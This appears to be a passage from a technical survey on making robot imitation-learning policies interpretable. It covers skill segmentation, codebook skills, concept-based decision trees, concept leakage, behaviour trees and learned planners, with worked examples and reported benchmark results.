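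An invented example illustrates the alternation. A person demonstrates picking up the bread in six frames, using only two actions, moving the arm (M) and closing the fingers (C). The recording is M, M, C, M, C, C because the person began to close the fingers too early and then moved the arm again. The demonstration starts with skill 1 and switches once to skill 2. The current termination rule makes all five possible boundaries equally likely. At the start, skill 1 outputs M with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, and these probabilities are reversed for skill 2.

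For each boundary, the algorithm multiplies six numbers, 2/3 for every action that suits its skill and 1/3 for every action that does not:

| Skill 1 ends after frame | Actions that suit their skill | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 16/729 | 1/7 |
| 2 | 5 of 6 | 32/729 | 2/7 |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 16/729 | 1/7 |
| 4 | 5 of 6 | 32/729 | 2/7 |
| 5 | 4 of 6 | 16/729 | 1/7 |

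The last column gives the probability of each boundary. The probability that skill 1 was under way in a given frame is the sum of the shares of all boundaries that come at or after that frame:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded action | M | M | C | M | C | C |
| Probability of skill 1 | 1 | 6/7 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 0 |
| Probability of skill 2 | 0 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 | 6/7 | 1 |

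Now the algorithm updates the sub-policies. The frames with action M carry a weight of 1 + 6/7 + 3/7 = 16/7 for skill 1, out of a total weight of 3. The best new probability of M under skill 1 is therefore 16/21, or about 0.76, instead of 0.67. By the same calculation, the probability of C under skill 2 also rises to 0.76. The likelihood of the recording, averaged over the five boundaries, rises from 0.031 to 0.036. With the termination rule still fixed, further rounds bring the two probabilities to about 0.785, where they stop changing. (This example jumps to the best value in each round, whereas DDCO only takes a small step towards it.)

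The skills are now more distinct, and skill 1 could be called "reach" and skill 2 "grasp". But the boundaries after frames 2 and 4 were equally probable at the start and remain so after every round. A screen has to show one of them, and the choice determines the label for frames 3 and 4, a third of the recording.

Krishnan and colleagues choose the number of skills by cross-validation. They train on 90 per cent of the demonstrations, measure the likelihood of the remaining 10 per cent, repeat this ten times and keep the number with the highest average likelihood. This favours divisions that predict new demonstrations, whether or not people can read them. The chosen number depends on both the task and the type of sub-policy, so a developer can't treat it simply as the number of steps in the task. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a box, the team found five skills when each sub-policy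 was a linear function, and two when each was a small neural network. The task has two ways of pushing, which the team calls forehand and backhand.

The team named the skills by looking at the segments already discovered. For needle insertion, they found that two skills "roughly" corresponded to grasping and lifting the needle, and the other three to different ways of turning it. In a second task, sorting needles from a pile, they also examined which inputs each of four skills relied on. One depended mainly on the suggested grasp point, another almost entirely on the image, and two on the position of the arm and gripper. They note that this analysis is coarse, but it ties each skill to the inputs the network uses rather than to the researchers' impression of the video.

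Task success is weak evidence that the steps are meaningful. In the needle experiment, a competing policy divided purely by time, with a separate network for each of the 15 time steps, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while a single network succeeded in 3. The attempts were few, but they suggest that even a meaningless division may help a robot.

Option-GAIL, which Jing and colleagues introduced in 2021, also alternates between inferring hidden steps and improving the policy. Unlike DDCO, it has the robot perform the task itself, usually in simulation, while a second network learns to tell the robot's combinations of observation, action and step from those in the demonstrations. The policy then learns by reinforcement learning to make the two hard to tell apart. This requires a simulator or a great many robot trials, whereas DDCO needs only the recordings, but it lets the policy train on the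 situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to. It does little to improve the explanation, because the step labels for the demonstrations are still only estimates from the current policy.

### Several divisions, one likelihood

Ties like the one in the six-frame example are a general problem. The likelihood only measures how well the whole model predicts the actions, and the model can predict them equally well with very different divisions of the demonstrations.

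The simplest case is renumbering the skills. Swapping the sub-policies, termination rules and selector positions of skills 1 and 2 leaves every probability unchanged. Five skills can be numbered in 120 ways, and the robot behaves the same under all of them, but a developer who retrains it may find that "skill 3" in the new log was labeled "skill 5" in the old one.

A skill can also split into two with identical sub-policies and termination rules. The selector can then divide its probability between them in any proportion without changing the likelihood, and the log will show a change of step where the robot did nothing new. Skills can merge too. In the six-frame example, the sub-policies did not use the image. A sub-policy that uses the distance between the fingers and the bread can move the arm when they are far apart and close the fingers when they are near, so a single skill will reproduce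 the recording as well as two. Krishnan and colleagues encountered both problems. With very flexible sub-policies, one skill sometimes took over most situations, and in other runs several skills did essentially the same job. In a third kind of failure, the selector bypassed the skills and issued every movement command directly.

They reduced these failures in two ways. Before the alternation began, they grouped similar observations into clusters and trained one behaviour-cloning policy on each cluster as a starting point. They also trained the skills first, with a selector that picked each one equally often, and trained the real selector afterwards. These measures made the results more consistent over ten runs with different starting values. However, runs that start from similar clusters may well end with similar skills, so the agreement could come from the clustering rather than from steps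 present in the demonstrations.

One would like a theorem that says when the recordings determine the steps. Zhang and Paschalidis's guarantee from the first section presupposes that the demonstrator followed a policy over options. Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, ask an earlier question: what kind of thing is the hidden variable? They distinguish three possibilities for a variable d that accompanies a state s and an action a:

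- a **confounder** influences both the state and the action, as the weather might;
- an **intermediate** variable passes the influence of the state on to the action;
- a **selection** is a result of both. The demonstrator aims at a subgoal, and the recordings contain only combinations of state and action that serve it.

They argue that subtasks are selections, and that methods such as DDCO maximise the likelihood under a structure that researchers chose by intuition. In their statistical test, the subtask variable d is a selection if the state still carries information about the action once d is known. If d were a confounder or an intermediate variable, knowing it would remove that connection. They add a second condition, which links the subgoal at one moment to the action at the next, and d is a selection if and only if both conditions hold.

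The result rests on several assumptions. The variables must have the independencies that the causal diagram implies (the Markov condition) and no others (faithfulness). In the basic version, d can play only one of the three roles, and must play the same one at every moment. Qiu and colleagues relax the first of these restrictions. The diagrams also contain no direct arrow from state to action, which Qiu and colleagues defend by saying that a policy describes an inference from state to action, not a cause. But such an arrow seems natural if a demonstrator reacts to what they see, for example by stopping when the bread slips. The state would then stay connected to the action whatever d was, so the test could no longer distinguish the three cases.

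Even if all the assumptions hold, the test identifies only the type of the hidden variable, not its boundaries. To locate those, Qiu and colleagues define subtasks as the smallest set of options that can account for every stretch of the recordings, with different options wherever the same state calls for different actions. At a crossroads, for example, turning left and turning right must belong to different subtasks. Requiring the smallest set rules out needless splitting, but that set may not be unique. Both of the tied divisions in the six-frame example use two skills, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one.

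### A codebook of skills

Later systems replace DDCO's separate sub-policies with a single network that receives a skill code, one of a limited set of learned vectors. *LISA* (Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2022) connects these codes to language to try to make them interpretable. Each demonstration comes with one written instruction, such as "close drawer", but has no labels showing where one step ends and the next begins.

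LISA's selector reads the instruction and the observations so far and outputs a vector z̃. The system then replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a list of K vectors, the codebook:

z = the entry z^k for which ‖z̃ − z^k‖ is smallest

For a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs, the codebook has 20 entries of 16 numbers each. The lower network takes the observations and the code z and outputs the action. The training loss combines the behaviour-cloning error with a penalty on the distance between z̃ and the chosen entry. During training, each entry gradually moves towards the vectors the selector assigns to it.

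LISA's lower network does not receive the instruction. Information about whether to close the drawer or turn the faucet has to reach it through the code, at least until the arm's position reveals the task. This gives more reason to expect the code to affect the robot's actions than in a system whose lower level also receives the instruction. With camera images, LISA succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts on six tasks, compared with 15 per cent for a similar network without skills.

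LISA does not learn when a step ends. The selector picks a code, the lower network keeps it for ten time steps, and then the selector picks again. The recordings for the simulated arm are 20 time steps long, so over that length each run has exactly two "steps", whether the instruction was to close a drawer or to move a mug. A boundary in the log therefore carries no information about the task. In BabyAI, a grid-world navigation game in which demonstrations average 84 time steps, Garg and colleagues tried other intervals:

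| Time steps per code | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 32% | 52% | 47% | 47% |

An interval of 10 would divide an average demonstration into nine pieces and an interval of 50 would divide it into two, but both were equally successful. These figures come from a single training run, but they again suggest that a model can perform well with very different ways of dividing a demonstration into steps. Garg and colleagues propose learning when each skill should end as future work.

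Zheng, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Interpretable Robotic Manipulation from Language*, use a simple rule to place the boundaries instead. Their system, Ex-PERACT, starts a new segment when the joints almost stop moving or when the gripper opens or closes. They assume that each segment has one subgoal, and they choose the code for each moment by majority vote among observations from the same segment. "Take the steak off the grill" might become moving to the steak, picking it up and putting it down. The rule needs almost no computation and always gives the same boundaries, but it also ends a step when the demonstrator hesitates, and it misses a change of purpose during a smooth movement. The lower network in Ex-PERACT receives the instruction as well as the code, so it can perform a task correctly even if the code is uninformative.

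### What a code's name rests on

To find out what LISA's codes mean, Garg and colleagues map them to words. They give the robot an instruction, let it act and record every code that the selector uses. Then they associate every word of the instruction with each of these codes. After many runs, each code has a list of frequent words, which they display as a heat map or a word cloud. The word cloud for code 14, for instance, consists mainly of words for closing a drawer.

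The procedure cannot determine which part of an instruction a code belongs to. If the robot uses codes 3 and 7 for "close drawer and turn faucet left", both codes receive the words "drawer" and "faucet". The team acknowledges that the maps can be noisy for this reason. The patterns for the simulated arm are also clear partly because its tasks share few words. A code that appears only during drawer tasks will get drawer words even if it only moves the arm towards the table.

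The map also shows only when the selector uses a code, not what the arm achieves with it. Code 4 is named "turn faucet left", and the paper illustrates it with pictures of a run, but the table of success rates shows that LISA completes this task in 0 per cent of attempts. An operator who saw the label would know roughly what someone had asked for, but would be wrong to expect the faucet to turn.

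Garg and colleagues have better evidence for code 14. When they switched the selector off and kept the code fixed for a whole run, the robot closed the drawer in most cases from different starting positions. They also tested whether the selector chose the code because of the instruction or merely because the drawer was open. With the drawer wide open, "close drawer", "close container" and "push drawer" each led to code 14 in all 20 runs. Instructions to open, pull, move or rotate the drawer never did, and neither did instructions to close or push the mug or the faucet. This is convincing evidence that the selector uses code 14 only for closing the drawer. But closing the drawer is also the task at which LISA succeeds every time, so it can't be assumed that the other 19 codes would pass the same tests.

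In a further experiment, a person read the word clouds and chose code 14 for 20 time steps, then code 2 for another 20, to carry out the instruction "close drawer and turn faucet right". One attempt worked. In another, the robot closed the drawer but pulled it open again while trying to turn the faucet. Garg and colleagues explain that the codes depend on the course of the movement as well as on language, and that people can read only the language part. Code 2 may mean "turn faucet right" only when the arm starts from positions where the selector normally uses that code.

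Ju, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Mutual Information for Language Conditioned Skill Discovery on Imitation Learning*, question whether LISA finds stable codes in the first place. When they trained it with the official program on the same simulated arm, most of the 20 codes remained unused, and the selector sorted all the tasks into only two kinds of skill. Success rates fell far below the published ones:

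| Input | Garg and colleagues' own figure | Ju and colleagues' rerun | Rerun with unused codes reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of arm and objects | 66.7% | 6.7% | 43.4% |
| Camera images | 40% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

Ju and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so they had less reason than Garg's team to search for settings that make LISA work. Garg's team averaged its figures over three training runs, so its success was probably not due to chance. A developer would still want to know which outcome to expect. If the codes collapse after an unlucky start, the word map from one good run does not describe the method in general.

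The rival method resets rarely used codes during the first 200 rounds of training and adds a network that must reconstruct the instruction's meaning from the sequence of codes. Its word map shows all 20 codes in use, many of them matching particular words. Part of this match is a direct result of the added network, which trains the codes to carry the instruction's meaning, so the map is weaker evidence about the arm's movements than it looks. Not every code has a single meaning. Code 0 covers both turning the faucet to the right and opening the drawer, which Ju and colleagues find reasonable because the faucet stands in front of the drawer. Sharing a code is efficient for the robot, but an operator who sees code 0 cannot tell whether the robot is about to turn the faucet or open the drawer.

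### Using every code, and reading them one at a time

Learned codebooks often have unused codes, which *STAR* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) traces to a shortcut in training. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so the usual method copies the gradient at the codebook entry back to the vector z̃. All vectors that share an entry receive the gradient in the same form, wherever they lie around that entry. STAR rotates the gradient according to the angle between each vector and its entry, so that vectors can move apart and use other codes.

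In Li and colleagues' comparison, the usual method used 7 of 16 codes and STAR used all 16. They also report that the average code accounted for 6.25 per cent of uses, close to an ideal even spread, but the average over 16 codes is always 100/16 = 6.25 per cent, however unevenly they are used. On a benchmark of 130 simulated tasks, STAR succeeded in 93.6 per cent of attempts, and in 91.0 per cent without the rotation. Using more diverse codes seems to help the robot somewhat.

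STAR's codes may not help a person understand what the robot is doing. STAR describes each short movement with a sequence of codes, the first for the rough motion and the later ones for refinements, so a person would have to interpret combinations. Another part of the network also computes a continuous correction from the images and the instruction and adds it to the action that the codes specify, so two runs with the same codes can produce different movements. The developer still has to set the size of the codebook by hand.

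In *QueST*, Mete, Xue and colleagues (2024) move further from treating each code as a step. Their encoder turns a sequence of, say, 32 actions into eight codes from a list of about a thousand, without using the image or the instruction. They state that individual codes "do not represent anything meaningful" and that only a sequence of codes stands for a particular motion. To show that the sequences make sense, they plot them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. Approaching, picking and placing movements from different tasks appear near one another. The researchers judged this by eye, and the plot provides no names to display while the robot is working.

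The statement applies to QueST's design and does not refute LISA, whose lower network acts on one code at a time. But codes that a person can read one at a time may be worse for learning new tasks. When Mete and colleagues replaced their decoder, which looks at all the codes together, with a conventional one that mirrors the encoder, success fell only from 88.6 to 86.3 per cent on 90 familiar tasks, but from 68.8 to 45.4 per cent on new tasks with five demonstrations each. The codes that worked much better on new tasks depend on each other, so a person cannot read them singly.

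### Checking a segmentation

A developer can test the system's step boundaries by comparing them with ones people have marked. Two or more annotators mark the same recordings without seeing the system's output. The developer then counts how many of their boundaries the system matches to within, say, half a second, and how many extra ones it adds. The extra ones matter because a system that started a new step at every frame would match every human boundary. If the annotators agree with each other on only 80 per cent of the boundaries, for example, it would be unreasonable to demand more from the system. A low score doesn't prove that the division is wrong, since treating two parts of a human step differently may work better for the robot, but it does show that the operator will need more than a familiar word to understand the steps.

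Another test is to train the system several times with different random starting values and compare the labels. The comparison has to ignore how the skills are numbered, because the numbering is arbitrary. Krishnan and colleagues use normalised mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one set of labels from the other. It is 1 if the labels match apart from their names and 0 if they are unrelated. For the two equally likely divisions of the six-frame example, it is only about 0.27, although the skills are the same and only the boundary has moved.

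If the score across runs is low, an explanation should not rely on the labels from any single run. A high score is harder to interpret, because a fixed rule gives the same boundaries every time, even if it just cuts each recording into three equal parts. Ex-PERACT's rule for keyframes is fixed in this way. The developer should also vary anything that could produce agreement artificially, such as the initial clusters in DDCO, and repeat the training with some of the demonstrations left out.

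The skill names need a separate test. Krishnan and colleagues named their skills after examining the segments, and Garg and colleagues relied on the words of the instructions, so in both cases the people who judged the names already knew what the robot was supposed to do. A fairer test would show clips of one skill to people who know neither its label nor the instruction, and ask them to describe what the arm is doing. A second group would then match these descriptions to new clips, including clips in which the robot fails. With 20 skills, guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. For LISA's code 4, the first group might well write "moves towards the faucet" instead of "turn faucet left", and their description would be more useful on the operator's screen.

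## Making the choice of the next step readable

An operator who wants to know why the robot is opening the microwave door has to be able to follow the selector's rule. Researchers have built readable selectors from decision trees over named concepts, from behaviour trees and from symbolic planners. (A robot that opens medicine bottles uses a learned grammar, which a later section covers.)

### Choosing a step by testing concepts

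*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree that tests concepts such as "bread inside microwave" one at a time. One of its four tasks is a longer version of the running example, in which a robot arm opens the microwave, puts the bread in, closes the door, turns the switch, opens the door, moves the bread to a plate and closes the door again. Separate controllers, trained beforehand, carry out the movements.

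A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the task, the list of skills and the correct order of steps, and proposes concepts that a camera can show, such as whether a door is open or one object is inside another. People then remove suggestions that are ambiguous, irrelevant, redundant or impossible to see, leaving eleven concepts for the bread task.

GPT-5.1 then labels each concept in the recorded images as 1 (true) or 0 (false), with instructions to use 0 if uncertain. A 0 for "bread inside microwave" can therefore mean that the microwave is empty or that the door blocks the view. To save queries, the team uses GPT-5.1 to label only the first of the 50 frames kept from each step, then copies those labels to the other 49. The bread task has five demonstrations of seven steps, so the model labels just 35 images. The 50 frames cover about five seconds, so if the door swings open in that time, some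 images of an open door are labelled "closed". Wen and colleagues acknowledge such errors but found that the shortcut worked well in practice.

The next stage trains a small model to estimate the concepts without GPT-5.1. A fixed image network turns each camera image into a list h of 512 numbers. For each concept k, the system computes a score between 0 and 1:

c_k = σ(p_k · (w_k · h) + q_k)

Here w_k is a list of learned weights, p_k and q_k are learned numbers that scale and shift the result, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises two losses together:

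L = L_concept + λ · L_skill

L_concept is small when the scores match GPT-5.1's answers. L_skill is small when an auxiliary linear classifier can predict the demonstrated skill from the scores alone. The weight λ sets how much L_skill counts.

Finally, a standard algorithm builds the decision tree, picking for each node the concept and threshold that best separate the demonstrated skills. Each node compares its concept's score c_k with its threshold τ. The path follows the "no" branch if c_k ≤ τ and the "yes" branch otherwise, until it reaches a leaf labeled with a skill. Wen and colleagues allow at most seven tests per path, and the average path had between three and six. Because the robot chooses the skill by following the path, the path is a faithful explanation of how the scores led to the skill, though it does not explain how the image led to the scores.

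A second version of the tree also receives the scores from the previous step, which it needs for the bread task. In that task, the robot faces a closed microwave with the bread inside both before and after turning the switch, and none of the eleven concepts records whether the microwave has run. The previous scores can distinguish the two situations because the door was still open one step before the robot has to turn the switch, but already closed one step before it has to take the bread out. A rule based on this difference treats "the door was closed a step ago" as a sign that the bread is warm. An operator would need to know the task to understand the rule, and the robot would take out cold bread if the switch had failed to turn.

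### How far the tree gets before its first mistake

Wen and colleagues report a completion rate, which stops counting at the first wrong choice:

completion rate = correct choices before the first error / number of steps in the task

In the bread task, four correct choices followed by a wrong one give a completion rate of 4/7, or 57 per cent, even if the last two choices are right. Whenever the selector chose wrongly, the team recorded the error and had the robot perform the correct skill instead. The robot therefore never had to continue from the results of its own wrong choices, and the completion rate is not the share of runs in which it finished the task.

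The table gives the average and standard deviation over five training runs, in per cent. The linear rule takes a weighted sum of the same concept scores instead of testing them one by one.

| Task | Steps | Tree, current image only | Tree with history | Linear rule with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits-Snacks (putting food away) | 9 | 96 ± 3 | 95 ± 6 | 100 ± 0 |
| Heat-Bread | 7 | 36 ± 7 | 85 ± 5 | 80 ± 4 |
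| Cola (preparing an iced drink) | 9 | 78 ± 6 | 95 ± 4 | 87 ± 2 |
| Coffee (brewing by hand) | 11 | 23 ± 14 | 37 ± 17 | 18 ± 6 |

Adding history more than doubled the rate on the bread task, which fits the closed-door problem. On Coffee, 37 per cent means about four correct choices out of eleven, but the spread is so wide that one training run might produce a tree that gets two steps right and another might produce one that gets six. The team also tested Coffee in only five episodes, so the apparent benefit of history there could be chance.

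The tree roughly matched or beat the linear rule on most tasks. It is also easier to read, because a path through it on the bread task has about four tests, while the linear rule uses more than 15 weights for each skill. When the team gave a vision-language model the history and asked it directly for the next skill, it reached 68 per cent on the bread task and 5 per cent on Coffee.

### A score of 0.555 that counted as "no"

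In one test, the bread was in the microwave and the robot should have closed the door. The score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, below the node's threshold of 0.578, so the path followed the "no" branch and ended at "open microwave". When Wen and colleagues set the score to 1 and left everything else unchanged, the path ended at "close microwave".

They describe the score of 0.555 as underestimated, which is fair, since the bread was plainly there. But L_concept pushes each score towards the share of "true" labels among similar images, so 0.555 would normally mean that the bread is slightly more likely to be inside than not. The tree counted it as "no" because the algorithm had chosen the threshold to separate skills, not to separate true from false. With a threshold of 0.5, the same score would have counted as "yes".

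The threshold can also be so low that a concept counts as true when the model's estimate is that it is probably false. In the Fruits-Snacks task, the threshold for "cabinet door open" was 0.29, so a score of 0.35 would count as "yes" even though it means the door is more likely to be closed. In the error that Wen and colleagues show for this task, the door was open but the score was 0.20. This is below both 0.29 and 0.5, so the mistake came from the concept model.

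These two errors need different fixes. A developer who reads only "bread inside microwave: no" might collect more images of bread when changing the threshold could have been enough. A screen that showed the score and the threshold would let the developer tell the two errors apart.

Wen and colleagues also have a procedure for finding the concept to edit. Once someone has named the correct skill, the procedure searches all paths that end in that skill for the one that shares the most nodes with the path the robot took, then picks the concept where the two paths diverge. It picks this concept even if its score was right, so a person has to compare the score with the image. One edit may not be enough, because the new branch can contain further tests. The edit also corrects only the current decision, so if the same scene appears again, the score will still be 0.555. Wen and colleagues show one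 successful edit for each task but do not show how often a single edit works.

### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score can also contain information that has nothing to do with the concept, a problem known as **leakage**. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the result to predict (here the next skill), c stands for the true yes-or-no answers, ĉ for the model's scores, and H for the remaining uncertainty in bits. Leakage is therefore how much the scores still help once the true answers are known.

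Leakage could make an explanation false, as an invented example shows. Suppose the tree uses only the current image. The door is closed, the bread is inside, and the right step is equally likely to be turning the switch or opening the door. The true answers about the door and the bread leave one bit of uncertainty about the step. Now suppose the lit lamp of a running microwave raises the score for "bread inside microwave" from 0.7 to 0.9. A node with a threshold of 0.8 can then choose correctly every time, so the leakage is one bit. But before the microwave has run, the score is below the threshold, and the operator would read that the robot is turning the switch because the bread is *not* inside, even though it is.

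Leakage can occur even if nobody trains the scores to help with the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score two concepts for images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network predicted from these scores whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no fours or fives, so both true answers were always "no" and the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time. The score for "is a 4" depends on how much an image looks like a 4, which also gives some information about which other digit it shows.

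Training the scores and the task together can make leakage much worse. Ragkousis and Parbhoo tested this on digits with concepts such as thickness and length, which are not enough to identify a digit. A network that received only rounded yes-or-no values got 46 per cent of the digits right. Joint training with a high weight on the concepts gave 56 per cent accuracy on the digits and 91 per cent on the concepts. With a low weight, digit accuracy rose to 98 per cent and concept accuracy fell to 83 per cent. Most of that gain must have come from information that the concept names do not cover.

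The skill loss in ConceptTree can cause the same problem, since it rewards any change in the scores that helps predict the skill. Wen and colleagues varied its weight, λ, and reported results for the best tree depth at each setting. On Coffee, the completion rate rose from 44 per cent without the skill loss to 80 per cent with λ = 1. On Cola, it fell from 95 per cent at λ = 0.05 to 74 per cent at λ = 0.5, and they suggest that a strong skill loss can "over-distort" the concepts.

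Leakage could explain the gain on Coffee, but the skill labels may instead help the model overcome mistakes in GPT-5.1's answers. Completion rates can't distinguish between these explanations, but a developer could label some test images by hand and check whether the concept scores become more or less accurate as λ increases. The copied labels may also cause leakage. Because all 50 frames are labeled with the answers for the first one, a score may partly indicate which step is under way instead of what the scene looks like now.

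One sign of leakage is a path in the tree that tests the same score from the same moment twice, with different thresholds. A true-or-false property needs only one test per path, so a second test means the tree is using the size of the score and not just whether the property is true.

The simplest fix is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the selector uses it, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. How much performance this loses depends on how complete the list of concepts is. In Ragkousis and Parbhoo's test on intensive-care patients, a decision tree lost little more than one percentage point through rounding, whereas on the digits the rounded model performed far worse than the jointly trained one. Rounding also doesn't fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless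 yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo propose confining leakage to marked branches of a tree. They first build the tree from true yes-or-no answers, then extend a leaf only if the exact scores improve the prediction there. In a set of bird photographs, one extension separates two species of woodpecker by whether the score for a solid breast pattern is above 70 per cent. A robot developer could do the same to learn which choices rest on the plain meaning of the concepts.

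Some leakage may be worth having. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, and that a model without leakage then loses accuracy. He proposes training models to also perform well when a person sets all the concepts to their true values, which would keep corrections useful. He points out that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if a concept is missing. This is true of the bread task, which has no concept for warm bread. But an operator may be less likely to notice a false reason shown for a correct choice than to notice a wrong choice. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest a use for leakage that avoids this problem. If exact scores predict much better than rounded ones, the developer should look for a missing concept and add it.

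*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by comparing how well a simple classifier performs with predicted concepts and with true ones, starting with the concepts that should matter least. But a model can have low measured leakage because it ignores its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the architecture with almost no measured leakage predicts its result from the image rather than the concepts.

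### Behaviour trees from demonstrations

A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions so that the robot keeps checking what remains to be done. Part of a tree for the microwave task might look like this:

- Fallback: try these in order until one succeeds
  - Condition: the bread is in the microwave
  - Sequence: do these in order until one fails
    - Condition: the door is open
    - Condition: the gripper is holding the bread
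    - Action: put the bread inside

The controller runs through the tree from the top many times during a task. Each condition returns success or failure, and an action can also return "running". If the bread is already inside, the first condition succeeds and the robot skips the rest. If someone then takes the bread out, that condition fails and the robot starts over. An operator can read the reason for an action from its place in the tree. For example, the robot is putting the bread inside because the bread is not there yet, the door is open and the gripper is holding the bread.

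In *Combining Context Awareness and Planning to Learn Behavior Trees from Demonstration* (2021), Gustavsson, Iovino and colleagues build such trees from a few demonstrations. A person guides the arm by hand and selects "pick", "place" or "drop" on a screen. The team specifies in advance what each action requires and achieves. Picking, for example, requires an open gripper and leaves it closed around the object. The algorithm infers the goal from the end of the demonstrations and works backwards. It finds an action that achieves the goal, adds that action's requirements as new conditions, and repeats the process for each new condition.

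The trees can become too large to read. The tree for putting a cube in a box had 16 nodes, and the one for stacking two towers had 101. The tree for placing several cubes at marked positions in a larger box had 603, partly because the algorithm can treat the order of actions in the demonstrations as a requirement when it isn't one. Gustavsson and colleagues suggest a display that lets users collapse parts of the tree.

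They also asked 14 employees of a robotics company to teach the robot to stack three cubes and put a fourth in a box, and excluded two who had misunderstood the task or tried to trick the system. Of the remaining 12, seven chose the best actions and three used "drop" instead of "place" for stacking. "Place" requires the object to end up within 5 cm of its target, but "drop" allows 10 cm. If the tower fell and the cubes lay close together, the tree still counted them as in position, so the robot did not rebuild it. The condition was readable and its name was sensible, but its tolerance was too wide for the task. This resembles the microwave threshold, except that users could fix it by changing the action labels.

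*CoBT* (Jain, Long and colleagues, 2024) needs only one demonstration and no action labels. It divides the recording where the gripper's speed changes and describes each segment with three state variables: whether the gripper is open, whether the object is near another object or at its goal, and whether the gripper is near the object. "Near" means within 5 cm. Whatever changes during a segment becomes the effect that the action must achieve. For opening a drawer, the tree requires the gripper to reach the handle, close, bring the handle to its goal, open and move away. The same software makes the decisions and displays the task's progress, so the display matches what the selector is doing.

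The robot performed seven tasks, in normal trials and in trials where someone moved an object during the run:

| Task | Normal trials | Trials with a moved object |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Insert a cube into a slot | 16 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Erase a whiteboard | 19 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Open a drawer | 18 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| Pour from one cup to another | 17 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
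| Assemble a kit of three parts | 19 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Open a drawer and put a cube in | 19 of 20 | 4 of 5 |

The robot did the last two tasks by combining trees from other tasks. It succeeded in 176 of 190 trials overall, and most failures came from errors in locating objects or from the limits of the robot's joints. The three state variables work for all seven tasks, but they don't record whether some tasks achieved their purpose, such as whether the whiteboard is clean or the second cup is full. If the duster misses a stain but finishes in the right place, the tree will report success.

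In a pilot study, ten people who had never taught a robot by demonstration each demonstrated two of the tasks once. Nineteen of the 20 demonstrations produced a usable tree. These trees succeeded in 94 per cent of pick-and-place trials and about 87 per cent of drawer trials. The remaining demonstration led to contradictory conditions for consecutive actions. The questionnaires measured effort and ease of use, so they do not show whether the participants could read or correct a tree.

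### A planner that learns its own rules

Jain and colleagues decided in advance what a condition can be about, whereas Lorang, Lu and colleagues left this to an algorithm in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025). Each demonstration shows one skill and comes with a label such as "move", a picture from before and a picture from after. A person decides which pictures show the same situation. The result is a graph with situations as nodes and skills as arrows. For the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with three disks and three pegs, the graph has 27 nodes.

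A solver then searches for the simplest set of rules that would produce exactly this graph. Each rule specifies what a skill requires and what it changes. The solver doesn't give the conditions descriptive names. For a kitchen task, it found that "turn on" requires p2 to be false and makes it true, and that "wait" requires p2 and two other conditions and makes p4 true. A person who knows kitchens can read p2 as "the stove is on" and p4 as "the food is cooked". The solver could find p4 because cooked food can't become raw again, so the graph contains a one-way arrow. ConceptTree has no such condition for the bread.

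To set a task, the person picks a picture of the start and one of the goal, and a planner uses the rules to find a sequence of skills that leads from the start to the goal. The plan shows the purpose of each step. For example, the robot turns on the stove because waiting cooks the food only if the stove is on. Learned controllers then perform the skills.

Lorang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, using scripted demonstrations and giving the robot the positions of all objects. The method stacked cubes with nearly 100 per cent success after five demonstrations. It also solved the Towers of Hanoi, where ordinary and hierarchical imitation learning failed even with 500 full demonstrations. The other methods did not have the graph, so part of the advantage comes from the person who matched the pictures. The team attributes the remaining failures to the movements rather than the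 plans.

The method assumes a complete graph without errors. If a person matches two different situations by mistake, the solver may find wrong rules that look just as tidy, although Lorang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the solver coped well with noisy or missing data. The published procedure also runs the planned skills in order without measuring conditions such as p2. If someone turned the stove off, the procedure would continue as if it were still on, whereas a behaviour tree that checks the stove would detect the change.

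### What a person can read, edit and check

| | ConceptTree | Behaviour trees | Planner of Lorang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a step | Scores above or below their thresholds | A condition that does not hold yet | A later step or goal that requires it |
| Possible edits | A score for one decision, or a threshold for all later ones | Conditions, action labels and their order | The goal, the graph or a rule |
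| Possible checks | Scores against the camera image | Conditions against the scene, before and during a run | Rules and plan before a run |
| Fixed in advance | Skills and concepts | Actions and their conditions, or three state variables; tolerances | Skill labels, objects and matched pictures |

The planner would be most useful to someone who has to approve the robot before it runs, because the whole sequence is available in advance. An operator who has to notice that something has changed would be better off with a behaviour tree, if the tree has a condition for that change and is small enough to read. ConceptTree needs the least special setup because it works from an ordinary camera image, while Jain and colleagues used a motion-capture system and Gustavsson and colleagues put markers on the objects. But the words ConceptTree shows on the screen are also the least certain to match the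 scene.

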